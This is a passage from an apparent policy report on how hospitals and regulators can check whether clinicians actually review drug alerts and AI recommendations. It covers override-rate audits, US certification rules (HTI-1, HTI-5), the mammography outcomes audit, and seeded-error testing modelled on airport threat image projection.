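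An alert may also be correct in general but useless for a particular patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a chart review from 2022, counted an alert as clinically relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and helped the doctor. By that test, 7.3% of 382 alerts were relevant. The researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant, so the figure is probably lower than it would be for all alerts.

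Some alerts appear at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that was meant for doctors admitting a patient to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record. A sensible outpatient doctor would close it. A very high override rate is therefore a good reason to inspect the alert before blaming the people who override it.

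*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Much of the difference between specialties may come from their patients rather than from careless prescribing. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 4% of the alerts for those who had not. Rheumatologists presumably see many patients who have used these drugs for years.

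The same study contains modest evidence that prescribers paid attention to the alerts. They overrode 39% of the alerts for patients with moderately reduced metabolism and 30% for those with the most severely reduced metabolism. Closing every alert unread would not have produced this difference, unless something else about the patients or the alerts caused it. Such a comparison can provide some evidence of judgement without anyone watching the prescribers, which the overall override rate cannot.

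Software design also strongly affects the rate. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often a hospital's system intercepted questionable prescriptions at three alert levels.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

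The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to each level, so the level does not explain all of the difference. But the 96.9% should not be credited to careful doctors, because the system gave them little choice. A hospital can bring its override rate close to zero by making overrides nearly impossible, but this will harm patients who need an exception.

Most alerts in these audits follow fixed rules. Comparable audits of AI-based prescribing tools appear to be much rarer, and they need a somewhat different method. A reviewer can look up why two drugs interact, but when a machine-learning model flags an order, there may be no rule to look up, so the reviewer has to judge the order from the chart alone. Override audits also miss bad advice that doctors accept.

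### Two units with the same override rate

Suppose two hospital units each receive 1,000 alerts. In each unit, 200 alerts are warranted, meaning the doctor should change the order, and 800 are not. Doctors in each unit override 800 alerts.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 780 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Warranted alerts overridden | 20 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |
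| Overrides that were appropriate | 97.5% | 80% |

Doctors in Unit A miss 20 real dangers, while those in Unit B miss 160. Unit B's doctors override four in five warranted alerts and four in five unwarranted ones, as they would if they chose at random.

An override audit would distinguish the units, but its result for Unit B could easily mislead. A reviewer would find that 80% of the unit's overrides were appropriate, a higher share than either average Nanji reported. As with the sepsis alerts, if doctors override alerts without reading them, the share of appropriate overrides equals the share of unwarranted alerts. That share would have been about 93% in the 2022 chart review.

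The remedy is to sample accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. The auditor can then estimate

discrimination = share of unwarranted alerts overridden − share of warranted alerts overridden.

The difference is 97.5% − 10% = 87.5 percentage points in Unit A and 80% − 80% = 0 in Unit B. It can be zero at any override rate, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians review alerts well. A unit that accepted all 1,000 alerts would also have a difference of zero, and its patients would miss 800 prescriptions they should have received.

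A high score doesn't prove that doctors studied each alert. They may respond to the title alone, having learned that alerts about duplicate drugs are nearly always pointless and alerts about kidneys are usually right. Doctors with this habit would distinguish useful alerts from pointless ones on average, but they would miss the rare duplicate that could kill a patient. Auditors can test for the habit by calculating the score separately for each type of alert.

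### What an audit log holds

The hospital's audit log can add the sequence and timing of on-screen events. For the spironolactone order, the log and alert records together might show the following.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Doctor opens the patient's chart |
| 10:02:31 | Opens the laboratory results |
| 10:03:05 | Enters the order for spironolactone |
| 10:03:06 | Interaction alert appears |
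| 10:03:09 | Overrides the alert, giving the reason "will monitor" |
| 10:03:15 | Signs the order |

Researchers infer attention from the gaps between time stamps. Here they would infer that the doctor spent 34 seconds on the laboratory results and three on the alert. The order of events is often more informative than the time spent on any one of them. Three seconds is barely enough to read a paragraph about potassium, but the doctor had opened the results just before she prescribed, so she may already have known the patient's potassium level and expected the alert.

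But the doctor might have spent those 34 seconds on the telephone. Researchers usually handle idle screens by ignoring any gap longer than a fixed limit, and the choice of limit creates errors too. They would count a four-minute telephone call as reading if the limit were five minutes, and a 30-second limit would make them discard the 34 seconds in the example, although the doctor may have spent that time doing what a regulator would want.

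If a doctor leaves a shared computer logged in and a colleague uses it, the log also records the colleague's reading under the doctor's name. It omits anything the doctor learned from a printed list, a phone reference app or a conversation with the pharmacist.

Even an override can be hard to identify. Before the 2022 chart review, its research team counted an override whenever the log showed no change to the order at the time of the alert. The team then noticed that many doctors who appeared to accept an alert prescribed the same drug again later, so the 2022 review counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that checks only the first response to each alert will therefore underestimate how often its doctors reject alerts.

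### Checking logs against direct observation

Researchers can test a log by having someone watch clinicians work and comparing the two records. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt et al., 2017) used logs to study 142 family doctors in Wisconsin and validated the logs by direct observation. The doctors spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour workday on the electronic record. This validation supports using logs to measure hours spent on broad tasks. It is much weaker support for interpreting three seconds spent on an alert, because an error of a few seconds barely changes a daily total but could double or erase the time recorded for a single alert.

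For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and then interviewed them. The prescribers overrode 69% of the 199 alerts observed. An observer might hear a doctor discuss the interaction with a colleague, which no log would record, and an interviewer can ask why she dismissed the alert. But the sample was far smaller than the 24,849 alerts in the Harvard records, and prescribers may read alerts more carefully when a researcher is watching.

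Logs do not normally show whether a doctor opened the explanation of a recommendation. When the alert contains the whole explanation, there is nothing more to open, so the logs record only that the alert appeared and how the doctor responded. When the explanation is behind a link, the software can record clicks only if someone designed it to. Audit logs usually exist to track access to patients' information, and a page describing how an algorithm works contains none, so a privacy officer has little reason to care who opened it.

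### The US rules that create these records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main federal law on the privacy of medical records. The audit-control standard in its Security Rule requires hospitals, clinics and insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient information. Another provision requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs. A third requires them to give each user a unique identifier, so shared logins are a compliance problem as well as a research problem.

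The standard does not list the events a hospital must record, so a hospital could comply fully without keeping any evidence of whether doctors read alerts. It is mainly used to detect intruders and employees who look up their neighbours' records.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets more detailed requirements through its certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid reductions in some Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC's criteria include recording actions on patient information, protecting the log from tampering and producing audit reports.

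In January 2024, ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which added requirements for decision support. The rule distinguishes evidence-based support, such as a reminder that follows a guideline, from predictive support, which uses a model trained on data to produce, for example, a sepsis score.

For both kinds, HTI-1 required the software to give users access to "source attributes", a standard set of facts about where a recommendation comes from. For evidence-based support, these included the published source and the developer. The list for predictive support was longer and included the intended use, the training data and the validation results. *Unveiling Progress*, a commentary by the certification company Drummond Group, explains that many of these attributes were meant to let end users understand and assess the risks independently. The FDA asks for similar information under Criterion 4, but HTI-1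 set a fixed format and covered software that may not be a device. Developers also had to manage the risks of any predictive tools they supplied.

The rule's second requirement is more useful for verifying review. Certified software must let users give feedback on evidence-based support and let the hospital export the responses in a computer-readable form. The export must include the recommendation, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. An auditor could use it to draw the samples described above without building a special database.

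However, the export does not have to show whether the user opened the source attributes. It also may not cover every drug alert, because ONC certifies interaction and allergy checks on new orders under a separate criterion. ONC did not extend the feedback requirement to predictive support, so hospitals are not guaranteed such a record for sepsis scores and the other models whose reasoning is hardest to check.

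### What HTI-5 removes

ONC proposed to undo much of this in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. According to the Federal Register (2025), the proposal would have removed the source attributes, the risk management requirements and all the privacy and security criteria, including those for audit logs. HIPAA would still have required hospitals to keep logs, but ONC would no longer have certified that their software could produce them. ONC argued that certified software had made it harder for hospitals to use separate security products, such as an audit log from another company that covers all their systems.

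ONC argued against the source attributes because nobody appeared to use them. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care. ONC said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a single attribute since the first systems with them went into use at the start of 2025. It also had no evidence that the information had led hospitals to remove a poor algorithm. ONC concluded that it had wrongly assumed the attributes would be valuable.

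The claim about clinicians is plausible and fits the eye-tracking results from the mock intensive care ward, where doctors spent little of their extra attention on the software's explanations. But the lack of evidence proves much less than ONC suggests. HTI-1 did not require anyone to count how often users opened the attributes, and hospitals rarely publish such figures voluntarily. The attributes had been available for less than a year when ONC wrote the proposal, hardly long enough for researchers to study their effects. The developers who said that nobody used them were also asking ONC to drop the requirement.

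The attributes were also meant for use away from the bedside. A pharmacist or a purchasing committee might consult them once before the hospital switches a tool on, and that single reading could protect thousands of patients. ONC's stronger argument is that the requirements burdened developers of certified records while many other companies sold similar AI tools without having to meet them. That could justify extending the rule to those companies as much as removing it, though ONC says its legal powers are limited.

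The proposal received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep both the decision-support and the security criteria, and warned that removing the security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to care providers.

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of the changes described here take effect on 28 December. The rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 that ONC had proposed. It revises the decision-support requirements rather than abolishing them, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* describes.

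| Requirement | HTI-5 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source attributes | Remove | Removed |
| Risk management for predictive support | Remove | Removed |
| Feedback and export for evidence-based support | Keep | Kept |
| Audit-log criteria | Remove | Kept |
| Safety-enhanced design, including usability tests | Remove | Developer attests instead of reporting tests |

Certified software must still be able to record how users respond to evidence-based recommendations, but it no longer has to show users the source attributes that explain them. For predictive tools, the certification rules will not require the attributes or the export. The change to usability testing also matters, because testing the finished product with real users gave developers one of their few chances to discover that people misread their alerts.

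The final rule does not change Criterion 4. Developers can usually judge for themselves whether they meet that criterion, whereas an outside body certified the source attributes.

Developers may keep the attributes voluntarily, and hospitals can require them by contract. Hospital and clinician groups objected that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, possibly HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. If ONC brings back some form of disclosure, it could also require the software to count how often users open the information and report an anonymous total for each product. These counts would give ONC the evidence it lacked when it decided that nobody was reading the information.

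## Mammography: a federal audit of physicians' results

Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) of 1992, every facility that performs mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, must compare its physicians' readings with what pathologists later found, separately for each physician. None of the federal rules in the previous section requires a hospital to audit how its doctors respond to drug alerts. The FDA runs the MQSA programme and has required this evidence of physicians' accuracy for more than two decades, although it rarely asks for evidence of clinicians' review under device law.

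### How Congress gave the FDA this power

*Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires a facility to hold a certificate to take or read mammograms. To keep it, the facility must run a quality programme adequate to ensure accurate interpretation, use physicians with specified qualifications, and admit an inspector at least once a year. Only Department of Veterans Affairs facilities are exempt. Congress gave authority over this system to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegated certification to the FDA. In 1997, the FDA explained that Congress had acted in response to the growing number of breast cancer cases and deaths.

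Section 396, the limit on interfering with medical practice described in the first section, restricts what the FDA may do under the 1938 Act, but the mammography law is part of the Public Health Service Act. The mammography law also expressly covers how physicians interpret mammograms, so it meets the D.C. Circuit's requirement that Congress be very clear when it gives a federal agency power over medical practice.

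The duty falls on the facility, so a hospital that sends its mammograms to a radiologist in another city is still responsible for the reading. The FDA can fine a facility up to $10,000 for each failure to comply substantially with the standards, or suspend its certificate, without which it cannot offer mammography. The FDA has no similar power over a hospital that uses sepsis software.

### From a recall to a pathology report

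The FDA added the audit of outcomes by regulation; the statute's quality standards do not mention one. The current text of the regulation is in the eCFR.

Suppose a woman with no symptoms has a screening mammogram, and the radiologist marks it "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation", which counts as a recall. She returns for a diagnostic mammogram, with views chosen for the area in question. The radiologist rates the finding "Suspicious", so the mammogram counts as positive for the audit. A surgeon takes a biopsy, and the facility has to follow up the pathologist's result and compare it with the radiologist's report.

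If the facility later learns that a woman it examined has breast cancer, it must also review her earlier mammograms. This could reveal a cancer that the radiologist missed, but a woman with a normal result may later be treated at another hospital that never informs the facility. One commenter on the latest revision of the rules recommended linking the audit to cancer registries, which collect diagnoses across a region. The FDA (2023) replied that this was outside the scope of the rule, although facilities may do it voluntarily.

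At least once a year, the facility must calculate three measures for each physician and for the facility as a whole. In the table's example, a radiologist screens 1,000 women, recalls 100 and rates 15 of those as positive. Five of the 15 have cancer.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screening mammograms marked "Incomplete" | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of patients with positive mammograms who receive a breast cancer diagnosis within a year | 5 of 15, or 33% |
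| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found through screening, per 1,000 women screened | 5 per 1,000 |

The FDA's 2023 rule, which took effect in September 2024, made these measures compulsory. Facilities previously had to analyse their outcomes but could choose how.

The measures should be read together, because a radiologist could raise her detection rate by recalling every woman, at a recall rate of 100%. The American College of Radiology's *FUOM Basic Audit* describes the aim as finding a high percentage of the cancers while keeping further imaging and biopsies within an acceptable range. The College's audit also covers the share of cancers found at an early stage, a measure the FDA does not require.

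### Who sees the results, and what an inspector checks

Each facility designates a physician to review the audit at least once every 12 months. This physician tells the other radiologists their own results and the facility's overall results, and must document any follow-up action. The regulation doesn't specify which results require follow-up. The facility can decide who else sees the data and may discard them after the annual inspection that covers them.

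The inspector looks for written evidence of the analysis. FDA's *The Annual MQSA Inspection* tells facilities to show that the audit includes all positive mammograms, records whether each biopsy was benign or malignant, and gives the three measures for the facility and for each physician. FDA's *MQSA Inspection Procedures Version 7.0* (2015), a manual that predates the compulsory measures, tells inspectors to ask for a sample biopsy report and gives them six yes-or-no questions. These cover matters such as whether the facility does the analysis every year, but not whether the results are good.

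The FDA kept this approach when it made the measures compulsory. Inspectors generally check that the facility has calculated the measures, but the agency does not expect inspectors to record the values. A facility whose radiologists found only one cancer per 1,000 women could therefore pass this part of the inspection if it had calculated the measures and given the radiologists their results. According to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), inspectors were already checking that each facility had set up a system to record audit data.

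The FDA chooses to ignore the values, since the statute gives inspectors access to any record they consider necessary. According to the FDA manual, the requirement is meant to get radiologists to discuss their results with the reviewing physician, so a report that the facility prints on the day of the inspection isn't enough. Radiologists may well examine their mistakes more frankly if inspectors don't collect the values, but this also protects a facility that discusses poor results every year and changes nothing.

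If the FDA believes that poor quality is putting patients at significant risk, it can also order an outside review of a facility's images and make the facility warn its patients. But a low detection rate does not automatically trigger such a review, and the inspector may never have recorded the rate.

### How uncertain is one year of results?

There is also a statistical reason for not judging radiologists by their annual detection rates. If a radiologist screens 1,000 women in a year and finds five cancers, chance alone could have changed that number considerably. The standard error of her rate is

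√(0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 2.2 cancers per 1,000, nearly half the rate itself. With so few cancers, an exact calculation of the 95% confidence interval is better than one based on the standard error.

| Women screened | Cancers found | Rate per 1,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 to 11.6 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 5 | 3.2 to 7.4 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 5 | 4.1 to 6.1 |

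After one year, her result is compatible with a true rate of two per 1,000, which would be alarming, but also with a rate of ten per 1,000. At 1,000 screens a year, she would need 20 years to reach the precision in the last row.

Many radiologists read fewer mammograms than that. To remain qualified, a physician must interpret 960 over 24 months, an average of 480 a year. Even if all 480 were screening mammograms and her true detection rate were five per 1,000, she would have a 9% chance of finding no cancer in a given year (0.995 to the power of 480).

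Suppose the FDA nevertheless required radiologists who screened 1,000 women a year to find at least three cancers among them. A radiologist who finds an average of five cancers per 1,000 women would fail about one year in eight by chance. One who averages three, missing two of every five cancers that the first radiologist would find, would pass in 58% of years. Such a minimum would also encourage radiologists to recall more healthy women.

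Recall rates are much more reliable because recalls are common. With 100 recalls among 1,000 women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 12%. One year's audit can identify a radiologist who recalls women twice as often as her colleagues do, but it may take years to identify one who misses cancers.

Combining data makes audit figures more precise. The FDA has approved an alternative standard that lets separate facilities pool their results for the same physician, according to Health Imaging's *FDA allows multiple mammo facilities to combine outcomes audits*. A facility can also pool several years of results, but the radiologist's skill, patients and software may all change in that time. The overall figure for a facility with ten radiologists is more precise than the figure for one, but one radiologist's poor results can go unnoticed in it if the other nine do well.

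### What changes when software helps to read the image

Radiologists now often read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas or estimates the likelihood of cancer. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four radiologists missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms with AI assistance than without it. The audit attributes the joint result of radiologist and software to the radiologist alone.

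Suppose that six of 1,000 women have cancer, and the software flags 100 women, including five of the six. A radiologist who recalls those 100 without looking at any images has a recall rate of 10%. If the follow-up images are read competently, the radiologist's detection rate is five per 1,000. Both figures match those of the radiologist in the first table, who may have examined every image. The radiologist's audit results are satisfactory even though nobody independently reviewed the software's screening recommendations.

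As long as the software performs well, the women receive screening of ordinary quality, and it arguably makes no difference to their outcomes who found the cancer. But if the software starts to fail, for instance after a faulty update, the radiologist is supposed to catch its errors. In the experiments with planted mistakes, even very experienced mammography readers often followed wrong suggestions. The audit would probably detect the failure late, since it is weakest at finding missed cancers.

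There is also a legal objection. The statute requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and a radiologist who copies the software's answer has arguably not interpreted the mammogram. The court in the Cigna case reasoned similarly about medical directors who only pressed a button, although that case concerned the wording of insurance plans and a California law.

### Data that would separate the reader from the software

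To tell the radiologist's contribution from the software's, an auditor would need four things for each mammogram:

- the software's output, with the version that produced it;
- the radiologist's assessment before she saw that output;
- her final assessment;
- the eventual diagnosis, including cancers found elsewhere after a normal result.

The FDA requires facilities to keep the original images in a form they can display without the software's marks. A second radiologist can therefore read the same image unaided years later, which is useful for an audit. But facilities don't have to keep a marked copy, so there may be no record of what the software showed the first radiologist.

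With all four items, the facility could calculate the measures for the radiologist alone, the software alone and the two together. It could also check how she handled the software's mistakes. In the example, 95 of the 100 flags were false alarms. If she dismissed 50 of those and kept all five real cancers, she was almost certainly using some judgement, because dismissing 50 of the 100 flags at random would keep all five cancers only about 3% of the time.

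The software missed the sixth cancer. With only one such case a year, it would take decades of her own results to tell whether she catches what the software misses. The facility would have to pool many readers' data or use test cases, which the next section covers.

A first assessment for every woman would also take time, and many facilities might refuse. Without it, the auditor could still compare the software's output with the final assessment and the diagnosis. Disagreements in which the physician was right would suggest independent judgement, but agreements would remain ambiguous. Such records are feasible on a large scale. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a project in Moscow in which 33 users gave 8,406 responses to the software's output and agreed with it in 79.2% of cases. That figure alone has the same weakness as any other acceptance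 rate, but the 1,745 disagreements would be informative if someone matched them with pathology results.

### Has the FDA adapted the audit to AI?

FDA apparently has not yet updated its mammography program to address AI. In early December 2026, the list of recent changes on its *Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) and MQSA Program* page included nothing about AI. The two alternative standards listed, from 2024 and 2025, concern the wording of reports.

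The FDA has instead regulated AI in radiology as a medical device. In April 2026, it refused to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification, partly because of the limitations of post-market monitoring, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review). The agency already has a national system of post-market audits for mammography, which could reduce some of those limitations if facilities recorded the software's recommendations.

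The FDA could probably require this without a new law, because the statute already lets it set quality standards for the accuracy of interpretation, which is the basis for the existing audit. As a first step, facilities could report the three measures separately for mammograms read with and without AI. The comparison would be rough, because a facility may use the software mainly for difficult cases or only at some sites, but inspectors currently don't have to find out whether a radiologist's results involved AI.

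*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, cites earlier work that refers to the MQSA and suggests that such frameworks may serve as a model for assuring the quality of other AI applications. This approach is most promising where a later test shows whether the reading was right, as a biopsy does for a suspicious mammogram. It would be harder to apply to the antibiotic software, because a patient may recover on the wrong drug or get worse on the right one.

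## An audit that does not watch individual clinicians

Most software recommendations are never checked against a result as clear as a biopsy, so a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors review them has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. The audit described here is an illustration built from existing methods. No regulator prescribes it, and no hospital appears to have tried the whole combination.

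Suppose 40 doctors at one hospital use the antibiotic software from the first section. It makes 10,000 recommendations a quarter, and 500 of them are wrong, although nobody at the hospital knows that. Nobody tracks the doctors' screens, gaze or keystrokes.

### What the hospital would collect

Every quarter, doctors from another unit would judge a random sample of 300 recommendations, including some that the treating doctors rejected. Each reviewer would read the chart as it stood just before the recommendation and list the antibiotics she would accept. She would not see what the software recommended or what the treating doctor ordered until she had finished. The audit team could then count how many recommendations were wrong and how many of those the treating doctors accepted.

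A simple random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 wrong recommendations. The team could find more by first separating the recommendations most likely to be wrong, such as those for patients whose allergies appear only in free-text notes. If that group contains 1,000 recommendations and 200 of them are wrong, a sample of 150 from it and 150 from the other 9,000 would contain about 35 wrong ones. The team would have to weight the results, because each chart from the larger group represents 60 recommendations and each chart from the smaller one fewer than seven.

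The hospital would also calculate figures for the whole unit from records it already keeps. These could include how often doctors accept each type of recommendation, how many they handle per hour on duty and, if the software records it, how often anyone opens the explanation. Time stamps are poor evidence about one doctor and one order, as explained in the section on drug alerts, but a unit's totals can show that its doctors had too little time to review everything. *A Scalable and Extensible Logical Data Model* pooled logs in a similar way, removing users' identities and combining their activity under the single role "nurse".

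To find out whether doctors catch errors, the hospital would use seeded cases, in which it knows the recommendation is wrong. Doctors would see these cases in a training copy of the software, because a doctor who missed a planted error in live care might give a real patient the wrong drug. Each doctor would work through 20 past cases a quarter, at an ordinary pace and with the patients' identities hidden. In five of them, the audit team would have replaced a sound recommendation with a wrong one, ideally modelled on a mistake the software made in a real chart, since invented errors may be easier to spot. The other 15 recommendations would be sound, so a doctor couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

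Finally, the software would ask the doctor for a brief reason on a random 2% of accepted recommendations, after she accepts and before she signs. She might type "no allergy, normal kidneys, covers last week's culture", and a reviewer could check those facts against the chart. The answers would provide some record of why doctors agreed with the software. The unit would get about 200 prompts a quarter, or about five per doctor. At 15 seconds each, they would take about 50 minutes in total.

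Because the software chooses at random which orders get a prompt, the hospital can also compare orders with and without one. If doctors withdraw 4% of orders when they are prompted for a reason and 1% when they aren't, the prompt probably made some of them review the recommendation for the first time. But the prompts have less evidence behind them than any other part of the design, and doctors might soon answer every one with the same stock phrase.

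### From rejected errors to reviewed recommendations

Let *r* be the share of recommendations that doctors truly review, and *d* the share of errors they catch when they do. If doctors always accept advice they haven't reviewed, then

share of wrong recommendations rejected = *r* × *d*.

Suppose the 40 doctors see five seeded errors each and reject 130 of the 200, or 65% (95% confidence interval about 58 to 71%). To estimate *d*, the hospital gives similar cases to a group of doctors with plenty of time and asks them to check the basis for every recommendation. If they catch 85% of the errors, then

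*r* = 0.65 / 0.85 ≈ 0.76.

On these assumptions, the doctors reviewed about three quarters of the seeded errors. Even without a figure for *d*, the model implies that *r* is at least 0.65, because *d* can't exceed 1.

The estimate has a wide margin of error. If the 85% came from only 100 answers, the 95% interval for *r* is about 67 to 87%. The calculation also treats all 200 answers as independent, although a careful doctor probably does well on all five of hers. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one doctor's answers, the 200 answers are equivalent to only about 111 independent ones (200 / (1 + 4 × 0.2)), and the interval for the 65% widens to about 56 to 73%.

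The results describe the unit and can't be used to rate individual doctors, because each doctor sees too few seeded errors. If a doctor rejects three of her five, the 95% confidence interval for her rejection rate runs from about 15% to 95%, which is compatible with both near-total neglect and excellent judgement.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Doctors who review a recommendation in a hurry may catch fewer errors than they would in an unhurried test. If the true value of *d* at an ordinary pace is 0.70, then *r* is about 0.93, and the unit reviews nearly everything but does it badly. The seeded results alone can't distinguish a low *r* from a low *d*. The difference matters to the hospital because it should look at workload and habits if *r* is low, whereas a low *d* is more likely to come from the software's explanation or the doctors' training.

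The formula also estimates how often doctors review *wrong* recommendations, which they may review more often than right ones. In the mock intensive care ward, physicians looked longer at unsafe doses. If the software errs in 5% of cases, and doctors review 76% of its wrong recommendations but only 30% of its right ones, they would review about 32% of all recommendations. A regulator might not object to that rate, as long as doctors notice the cases that need review.

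The assumption that doctors always accept unreviewed advice matters less. If they reject 5% of it at random, *r* falls only from 0.76 to 0.75.

The most serious problem is that people behave differently when they know somebody is testing them. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* (2026) names this, the Hawthorne effect, as a source of bias in direct observation. Replay cases have the same weakness, and the audit also makes errors more common, at five in 20 instead of one in 20. A doctor who reviews 76% of the seeded errors in training might review only 40% of wrong recommendations on the ward. The unit would then reject 34% of the wrong recommendations there (0.40 × 0.85) instead of 65%.

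The chart sample provides a check. Doctors would have rejected about 12 of its 35 wrong recommendations at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one, so even this small sample could probably reveal the difference. The team would have to apply the same weights to both results and compare errors of similar difficulty in the test cases and on the ward. If the results disagreed, the hospital should trust the charts more, because they record what doctors did for patients.

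### Fake threats in real baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for at least two decades. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the security screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the projected image removed.

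Airports can test screeners with projected images of bombs during live work because missing one doesn't let a real bomb onto an aircraft. The projections also help because people, including doctors, are more likely to miss things they rarely see. A replay exercise loses much of that benefit because doctors know the hospital plants no errors on the ward.

The largest study of how well TIP measures performance is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The study measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A first indication of a screener's performance needs a reliability of at least 0.7, and decisions with consequences for an individual,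 such as compulsory training, need at least 0.8. On average, the airport needed 125 projected threats per screener in a half-year to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

Reliability rose with the number of threats in line with the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability ρ, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

In the airport's early data, about 100 threats gave a reliability of 0.7. For a test of five, *k* is 0.05 and the formula gives a reliability of about 0.10. If doctors varied as screeners do, about 90% of the variation in their five-case scores would be chance. A doctor who sees 20 seeded errors a year would need almost 11 years to reach 214. Doctors may differ from each other more than trained screeners do, which would shorten that time, but hardly enough to make one quarter's score useful. A 2005 paper, *Using Threat Image Projection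 Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, already recommended pooled data and a large, representative library of threats.

TIP scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. When a screener's TIP score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the hidden item were about 1.5 times as high. Screeners found 79% of the items in these tests but a larger share of the projected threats, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to detect 90% of real threats. They also describe an earlier study, published by Mitroff and colleagues in 2017, that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one data set and none in another.

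This supports using seeded cases to compare units or follow one unit over time, but gives less support for relying on the absolute value of *r*. A hospital that reports "our doctors review 76% of recommendations" would be making a stronger claim than airports can support after projecting millions of images.

The test can also become too easy. As the airport's average score rose towards 90%, screeners' scores differed less, and the number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the eighth. The screeners may have improved or just recognised old images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Some images also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) attributes this to visual artefacts and implausible scenarios. A seeded drug recommendation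 has no visual artefacts, but doctors would soon learn to search the free-text notes for an allergy if the audit team hid one there every quarter.

Unlike the airport's data, the replay exercise would show whether a doctor rejects too many recommendations, because each doctor's set includes 15 sound ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The airport's system recorded hits and misses for its projected threats but no usable false alarms, so a screener who reported a threat in every second bag could have looked good.

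### Radiologists who score each other's reports

Radiology has the closest medical precedent for the chart sample. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR), a radiologist reading a patient's new image also scores the report on any older images of the same area. A score of 1 means she agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an error that a radiologist should usually avoid. The method adds little work because she needs to look at the older images anyway.

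*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) explains that radiologists use peer review because following every patient until the correct diagnosis emerges would take too long and cost too much. Agreement between colleagues is an imperfect substitute, since two radiologists with the same training may miss the same thing. In that project, the workstation assigned cases at random, which stopped reviewers from choosing easy ones. But radiologists completed only 76% of the 2,241 assigned cases. If they skipped the difficult ones, the results would look better than they should.

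Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports three criticisms by Itri and colleagues: reviewers know what the first radiologist wrote, they often disagree with each other about scores, and random sampling is inefficient and misses many errors. The illustrative audit hides the doctor's decision from reviewers and has a second reviewer check some charts to measure disagreement. Oversampling risky cases helps the audit find more errors. A purely nonrandom review might find even more, but it couldn't estimate how common errors are.

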